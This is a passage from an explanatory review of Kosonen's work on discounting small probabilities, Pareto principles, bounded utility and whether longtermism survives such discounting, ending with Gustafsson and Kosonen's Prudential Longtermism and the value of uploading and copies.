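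The new argument still relies on Weak Pareto for Equal Risk, so Kosonen's reply remains available. Her reply is now more important, because Francis argues that rejecting Weak Pareto is the only serious way left to block the conclusion, as long as we can compare prospects that give a person different chances of existing.

Francis also derives a similar result from Weak Pareto and one very modest principle about personal prospects. Here is a version with invented numbers. There are a million groups of ten billion possible people, and a draw with 1,000,001 equally likely results. Each of the first million results brings one group into existence, and the last brings all of them into existence. You can choose between two prospects:

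- The first gives a group excellent lives if it exists alone, and mediocre lives if all the groups exist.
- The second gives a group mediocre lives if it exists alone, and excellent lives if all the groups exist. Its mediocre lives are slightly better than those in the first.

Each person has the same chance of an excellent life under either prospect, but the mediocre lives are better under the second, so the second is better for everyone. By Weak Pareto, it is also better overall. Yet it almost guarantees ten billion mediocre lives when you could have had ten billion excellent ones.

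A discounter with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 can resist this by ignoring the last result of the draw and preferring the first prospect overall. But if there are only a thousand groups, every result has a chance of about 1 in 1,000, which is too large to ignore, so discounting gives no reason to reject Weak Pareto.

Nebel's argument reveals the same gap. If a guaranteed mediocre life is better for Sally than a 1 in 1,000 chance of an excellent one, the second stage works with a thousand mediocre lives for each excellent life, and nobody's chance is negligible. To block this version by discounting, you would have to say that any chance above the threshold of an excellent life is better for a person than a guaranteed mediocre life. If the threshold is low, that comes close to the pursuit of tiny chances that Nebel calls absurdly reckless, while a high threshold means ignoring substantial risks.

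Francis counts Kosonen's reply among the serious reasons for rejecting Weak Pareto, but is inclined to keep the principle and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Rejecting the principle would leave other arguments for the conclusion unanswered, including those that compare populations directly, without involving risk. In the thesis, Kosonen cites Barrington's paper as a criticism without answering it. She commented on Francis's paper before publication, but she doesn't seem to have published a reply to either paper.

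### Bounded utility and Harsanyi's theorem

In the first chapter of the thesis, Kosonen combines total utilitarianism with bounded expected utility. You add up everyone's well-being in each possible outcome, then convert the total W into a bounded social utility f(W). Since there is no known limit to how many people might exist, f has to flatten out as the total grows.

In the risk-neutral case, what is best for Alice is whatever gives her the highest expected well-being. She has two options:

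- Safe gives her a well-being level of 1 for certain.
- Risky gives her a 50% chance of 1 + δ + ε and a 50% chance of 1 − δ, where δ and ε are small positive amounts.

Risky is better for Alice because it gives her an expected well-being of 1 + ε/2. But if f curves downwards around 1, we can choose δ and ε so that the possible loss of δ reduces social utility by more than the possible gain of δ + ε increases it. Safe is then better overall, although it is worse for Alice and better for nobody.

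As an example with invented numbers, let f(W) = W/(1 + |W|), which stays between −1 and 1, and let δ be 0.5 and ε be 0.1. Risky gives Alice 1.6 or 0.5, an average of 1.05, but its expected social utility is about 0.47, below Safe's 0.5.

Kosonen shows that even if Alice is cautious in the same way as society, the conflict returns once other people exist. Suppose we use the same f to judge what is good for Alice, and raise Risky's better result to 3. Risky is now better for her, with an expected utility of about 0.54. Now suppose that strangers have a total well-being of 100 if the coin favours Alice and zero if it doesn't, whatever she chooses. Her gain then adds only about 0.0002 to social utility, while her loss still reduces it by about 0.17. Safe is better overall because of how well off the strangers are, even though the choice doesn't affect them.

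A general proof covers every attitude to risk that Alice might have. In it, she is offered an even chance of gaining or losing some fixed amount. If social utility has a ceiling, refusing the gamble is better overall at some level of background well-being, and if social utility has a floor, taking the gamble is better overall at some other level. So when social utility has both, whichever option is at least as good for Alice, the other is better overall at some level of background well-being.

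The result fits with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If what is better for each person and what is better overall both follow the axioms of expected utility theory, and Ex Ante Pareto also holds, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights, it is their sum. A bounded, curved function of total well-being isn't such a sum, so anyone who adopts it has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises, Ex Ante Pareto.

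This is awkward because many utilitarians regard the theorem as one of the best arguments for their view. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, a LessWrong post, raises the same objection to applying a bounded function to total welfare.

According to Kosonen, average utilitarianism avoids the conflict if individual utilities are bounded. But it implies that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. A more recent paper, *Ex Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (2023), adds the objection stated in its title.

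### Comparing the costs

Kosonen concludes that Ex Ante Pareto doesn't favour bounded utility or discounting, since both violate it. It doesn't clearly favour fanaticism either. She notes that many theories have the same problem if individual utilities are unbounded, and cites an argument by Zachary Goodsell.

The violations differ in kind. Discounters can say that theirs arise only when chances that are negligible for each person add up to a chance that isn't negligible. Defenders of bounded utility can't say this, because Alice faces an ordinary coin flip. They can point out that prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, also prefer Safe when Alice is the only person. But prioritarians are concerned with how well Alice's own life goes. The bounded view is harder to justify because the well-being of unaffected strangers can determine whether her gamble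 is worth taking.

Both sides can also question the principle itself. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person, so the principle gives inconsistent results unless we restrict the descriptions. This seems to help discounters more. In the gunfire case, each named member of the crowd has a negligible risk, but "the first person to be hit" is certain to be injured if anyone is. Under that description, shooting is no longer better for everyone. Alice's case involves one known person and a coin, so redescribing her is less likely to remove the conflict.

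## Whether the far future still matters most

If the case for longtermism rests on a small chance of changing how the future goes, ignoring small chances seems to defeat it.

### The critic's case

Kosonen illustrates the worry with a second mugging, taken from Balfour. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secretive organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable. The stranger says that the brewery behind one of the pub's ales also develops vaccines but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal might save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. The stranger adds that a maximiser of expected utility will always have to check how each act affects the chance of extinction.

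*In Defense of Timidity* objects to longtermist giving because a donation to prevent extinction has only a tiny chance of producing an enormous benefit, while a donation to a good health charity is almost certain to help. If people may ignore chances below some threshold, they may choose the health charity. The paper applies this argument only to individuals, because a rich society can spend enough to raise its chances above any reasonable threshold. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, agree that this is one of the more plausible ways for their argument to fail, but they suspect that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism are too great.

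The critic, citing Kosonen's thesis, puts the chance that a $4,000 donation prevents extinction from a pandemic at 1 in 125 trillion. The thesis gives 1 in 50 trillion for $10,000, which is the same chance per dollar. The critic's figure is far below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 but 16 times Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, so someone who follows Monton can't ignore it.

The critic prefers a flexible threshold. In the essay's example, it starts at one in a trillion and can move between one in a billion and one in a quadrillion, depending on the options. One rule lets you lower the threshold when the option you would otherwise ignore has a much higher expected value than the alternative. The pandemic donation's probability falls within this range, so the donation might count after all if the future is large enough.

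Kosonen answers three versions of the critic's argument in her 2023 working paper and in the last chapter of the thesis.

### Whether the risks are too small

Kosonen argues that existential catastrophes, such as human extinction, are too likely to ignore, and she supports this with other people's estimates. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 6, with 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from unaligned artificial intelligence. Kosonen repeated these figures, which predate current AI systems, in a 2022 interview with the newsletter Future Matters. Her thesis also cites a survey published in 2018, in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. In her own calculations she uses a much lower figure from Greaves and MacAskill, 0.1% for the next 100 years.

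Other risks are smaller. The thesis puts the chance of extinction from an asteroid at least 10 km wide at 1 in 15 billion this century, and its estimates for an extinction-level pandemic run from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Someone who used Buffon's threshold would ignore the asteroid and perhaps the pandemic.

You could also make a large risk look negligible by dividing it into tiny ones, such as extinction between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 and extinction in the next hour. Kosonen answers that no acceptable way of describing outcomes would lead us to ignore a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe.

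Tail discounting gives Kosonen a reply that covers even the asteroid. It ignores only the best and worst outcomes, and extinction is probably neither. The future could be far better than extinction, or worse if suffering outweighs everything good in it. As long as both possibilities have more than a negligible chance, extinction lies between the ignored extremes, so tail discounting counts it however improbable it is, along with even a tiny reduction in its probability.

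This is a problem for *In Defense of Timidity*, because the critic assumes tail discounting. The critic treats a donation as a separate gamble, with a tiny chance of a huge payoff and otherwise nothing. Kosonen applies tail discounting to all the ways the world might turn out, and the donation slightly shifts the probability of a middling one. To dismiss the donation, the critic needs to apply discounting to the difference an act makes.

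### Whether the future is too small

The second argument is that even if the risks are large enough to count, not enough is at stake. Space settlement and digital minds could make the future population enormous, but they may be among the unlikely best cases that tail discounting leaves out. Without them, there may be too few future people for longtermism to be true.

Kosonen tests whether the far future still matters most using Greaves and MacAskill's example of Shivani, who has $10,000 to donate. Malaria bednets save a life for a little over $4,000, so Shivani could save about 2.5 lives. Kosonen counts longtermism as true in Shivani's situation if some other donation would add more than 2.5 lives to the far future in expectation.

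For AI safety, she assumes a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in the next 100 years, and that $1 billion of work would reduce this risk by 1% of its size. Shivani's share of the reduction is then

0.001 × 0.01 × 10,000/1,000,000,000 = 10^-10,

or 1 in 10 billion. To add 2.5 lives, the expected number of future people has to be 25 billion. The last column of the table assumes a constant population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years.

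| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in the risk | Future lives needed | How long humanity must be expected to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

Estimates of natural extinction risk suggest that humanity will last at least 87,000 years, which would mean about 12 trillion more people. If humanity lasts about a million years, as the average hominin species does, there would be 140 trillion. AI safety work does more good than bednets on either figure, while pandemic prevention does so only on the second. Asteroid detection does so only if humanity survives for more than half of the billion years or so that Earth will stay habitable.

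Kosonen's first two replies are in tension, because a high risk of extinction shortens humanity's expected future. If Ord's 1 in 6 per century were a constant risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last only about 550 years. That is still long enough to justify work on AI safety, and the argument doesn't depend on a remote chance of surviving for a very long time. In the 265-year case, almost all of the expected lifespan comes from the next 2,000 years, and the chance of surviving for 2,000 years is about 1 in 2,000.

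The far-future case for pandemic prevention and asteroid detection depends on the risk to humanity falling sharply after a dangerous period. Ord thinks humanity can reach that kind of safety. David Thorstad, whom Kosonen cites, thinks we probably aren't living in such a period. In a simple model he discusses, where the risk is the same every century, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century of human life.

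Her reply therefore works best for AI safety, but there it depends heavily on how much $1 billion can achieve. If the money were a thousand times less effective than she assumes, Shivani would need 25 trillion future lives, which would take about 180,000 years.

Kosonen also points out that reducing these risks might be right even if longtermism is false, since a catastrophe would kill people alive now. A rough calculation supports her. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 billion reduction in risk saves 0.8 of a life in expectation, about a third of what bednets achieve. If the risk from AI is 5% instead of 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved rises to 40. Shivani could then choose AI safety without counting anyone in the far future, if she is willing to act on a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

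### One person's chance of making a difference

In the *Future Matters* interview, Kosonen calls this the strongest of the three arguments. However large the risk and however long the future, Shivani almost certainly won't affect whether a catastrophe happens. State discounting, which ignores improbable states of the world, turns this into a reason to buy bednets:

| | State 1 (about 0.1%) | State 2 (1 in 10 billion) | State 3 (about 99.9%) |
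|---|---|---|---|
| Donate to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

Donating to AI safety makes a difference only in state 2. If Shivani ignores that state, the donation is no better than doing nothing, while bednets save about two lives for certain.

Which donations Shivani can ignore also depends on the threshold. With Monton's, she can ignore only the asteroid donation. Her chance of making a difference is 200,000 times his threshold for AI safety and 40 times for pandemic prevention. With Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, she would ignore all three.

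Kosonen first objects that state discounting leads either to circular preferences or to violations of dominance. She also finds the three states arbitrary, because an AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, some worse than others. If you treat each way as a separate state, each may be negligible even when your total chance of preventing a catastrophe is high, so you would ignore a real opportunity. But she grants that there might be a better way to divide up states, so she adds a reply that doesn't depend on these faults.

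Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. Five million defence systems could fire at it, each at a small cost and with an independent one-in-a-million chance of stopping it (the numbers are invented). If all the systems fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But suppose every operator ignores chances below 1 in 100,000. Each then ignores their own system's chance of success and considers only the cost, so no one fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits Earth.

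Derek Parfit called situations like this Each-We Dilemmas. If each of us does better by a theory's standards, we together do worse by them. The operators in the asteroid case could all be impartial altruists who accept the same moral theory, and they would still let the asteroid hit.

The standard answer to such problems is to appeal to expected benefits. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but it would affect millions of people if it did, so voting can be worthwhile. Discounters can't give this answer if they ignore the chance of deciding the election. Kokotajlo (2018) makes a similar point about ordinary precautions in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*. It is hard to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining the case for voting or fastening a seatbelt. A critic could choose a threshold low enough to preserve the case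 for seatbelts and high enough to exclude Shivani's donation, but would need a reason for putting it there.

### Counting what a group can do

To avoid letting the asteroid hit, discounters have to consider other people's choices. Kosonen calls this Collective Difference-Making, on which you should ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference, rather than whether you do. She argues that the critic then faces a dilemma. If Collective Difference-Making is plausible, Shivani should count the chance that she and other donors together prevent a catastrophe, and the case for longtermism still holds. If it is implausible, discounters would let the asteroid hit, and we should reject discounting.

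On the first side of the dilemma, discounters can still refuse the mugger. Even if a vast number of people faced the same mugger and all paid, it would still be unlikely that any of them would get a prize, because either the mugger has magical powers or he doesn't. Small chances add up only if they are sufficiently independent, as they are with the defence systems.

But the group's chance also has to be large enough. On Kosonen's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is just above Condorcet's threshold but only a tenth of Buffon's. She calls the estimate conservative, and with a 5% risk of catastrophe the reduction would be 1 in 2,000, which is above both. Her figures imply much smaller reductions for the other causes, about 1 in 2.2 million from spending $250 billion on preventing pandemics and about 1 in 300 billion from spending $1.2 billion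 on finding asteroids. She accepts that there may be some existential risks we can't affect even by acting together, and that discounting may therefore change what longtermists should work on.

It is also unclear why the group's chance should matter to you. Kosonen considers several justifications. Groups may have reasons to act that give each member a reason to do their part. An act may help cause a result without making a difference to whether it happens. Rule-consequentialists, who follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best consequences, would presumably fire at the asteroid. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, and if the other operators are enough like you, your firing is evidence that they will fire too.

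A commenter on an online *Summary* of the working paper finds these arguments unconvincing, at least for utilitarians. The commenter argues that utilitarians compare the results of the options they have, and the group's chance isn't a feature of any of those options, because you don't choose which rules everyone else follows. The commenter takes evidential decision theory more seriously, but doubts that your choice is evidence about what enough other people will choose, unless the universe is so large that it contains a great many agents like you.

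Kosonen herself raises further problems. One has to decide whose choices count, and whether to include children, animals or intelligent aliens. If distant aliens count, what you should do depends on what is happening in another galaxy. If they don't, you can end up in an Each-We Dilemma with them, in which every planet ignores its own small chance of stopping an asteroid and none survives. You also have no idea how many other agents face small chances, and if enough do, you may hardly ever be allowed to discount small probabilities, which defeats the purpose of discounting.

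She leaves these problems unsolved because her dilemma doesn't depend on solving them. If they are fatal, she says, that is a reason to reject discounting. This side of the dilemma is weaker than she suggests. Every view about tiny probabilities has some implication that is hard to accept, as her own thesis shows, and a committed discounter could accept the asteroid case as another. The commenter is close to this position and doubts that it matters much if a theory would have bad results when everyone followed it. Kosonen has shown that ignoring your own small chance of making a difference has implications that are hard to accept, but a critic who accepts them can still reject longtermism for individuals.

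### Prudential Longtermism

All of this assumes that future people's lives add value to the world. On person-affecting views, one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for someone. Almost anything we do changes who will be born later. If existing can't be better for someone than never existing, we can hardly benefit people in the far future, and the usual argument for longtermism fails.

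Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that the far future might matter even so, because some people alive now might live to see it. Prudential Longtermism is true of a person if our acts affect that person's expected well-being mainly through their effects in the far future, which again starts in 100 years. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* has a precedent for this idea in a footnote, which asks readers to imagine living until Earth is no longer habitable. If we did live that long, we would presumably care much more about the very long run than we do now.

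Treatments that stop ageing wouldn't stop accidents or every illness. Gustafsson and Kosonen assume that you would keep the death rate of an American aged 30, which is 0.13% a year. Your life expectancy would be about 770 years, of which about 94 fall in the next century and 675 after it. Without the treatment, they assume you have 50 years left. If q is the probability that the treatment works for you, most of your expected years are in the far future when

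675q > 94q + 50(1 − q),

which is true if q is above about 8%. They call this the weak version of Prudential Longtermism.

In the strong version, the far future matters overwhelmingly more, meaning that there are at least 10,000 times as many expected years after the next century as during it. Anti-ageing gives a ratio below 8 even if it is certain to work. Freezing your brain in the hope of later revival doesn't bring the ratio to 10,000 either, since something could still destroy the brain after you were revived. Both might help you survive until uploading, in which a computer simulates your scanned brain.

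A single upload might not be enough, even if it lasted for ages. Gustafsson and Kosonen take seriously the view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, through overlapping chains of memory and other connections. If each link is imperfect, the connection to you weakens with time. Suppose the upload keeps 99% of its psychology from one year to the next, and each year counts in proportion to what remains. Then even an endless life is worth only 99 full years to you, 63 of them in the first century. For the strong version, the upload would have to keep 99.9999% each year.

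Their route to the strong version is copying. Once a computer can run one simulation of you, it can run many. They argue that the well-being of all the copies adds up, using three cases:

- **A:** one copy lives for four happy years.
- **A+:** the same copy lives for four happy years, and a second lives for one.
- **B:** two copies live for three happy years each.

A+ is at least as good for you as A, because the first copy gives you everything it did in A. B is better than A+, because one copy loses a year and the other gains two. So B is better for you than A, although no copy in B lives as long as the one in A. The copies have the same reason to make more copies, and the growth in numbers can outweigh the weakening connection to you. The authors accept that this leads to a personal Repugnant Conclusion, on which enough copies with barely good lives are better for you than any number of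 copies with excellent ones.

The strong version requires that uploading arrives in time, that simulations are conscious, that survival consists in some kind of mental continuity, and that well-being adds up across copies. Gustafsson and Kosonen claim that a small chance of these technologies working is enough because the payoff is so large, not that any of them will probably work. They also discuss a statistical worry. If you were going to have an extremely long life or a vast number of copies, it would be surprising to find yourself so near the beginning, so being there may be evidence that you won't.

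An 8% chance is far above any proposed threshold for discounting, so the weak version still holds for people who are that optimistic about anti-ageing. The strong version is more vulnerable, because tail discounting may exclude the futures with enormous numbers of copies. In a footnote, Gustafsson and Kosonen admit that their reasoning may look fanatical. They reply that departures from expected utility theory are open to money pumps, but readers who discount anyway will want a further argument.

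Your donation is also very unlikely to be what brings an anti-ageing treatment forward in time for you, so the argument about making no difference applies here too. It doesn't apply to everything you might do, since avoiding an early death could make a real difference to whether you are alive when a treatment arrives.

One published objection is that you can wait to plan for the next thousand years until you know whether these technologies work, which you will find out within a normal lifetime. Planning now uses up part of what may be your only century, and you lose almost nothing by waiting. This is convincing for most decisions, such as how to save or what to learn, but less so for staying alive and funding research, which you can't put off until the treatment exists. The objector replies that these bring benefits within 100 years and so aren't longtermist. By Gustafsson and Kosonen's definition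 they are, even though looking after your health is familiar advice, because most of the benefit to you would come later.

Prudential Longtermism recommends accepting greater existential risks from AI than ordinary longtermism does, because fast progress in AI plausibly makes life extension more likely to arrive in time for people now alive. If life extension came a century late, an ordinary longtermist would see little loss as long as humanity survived, but people hoping to benefit from it themselves would die before it arrived.
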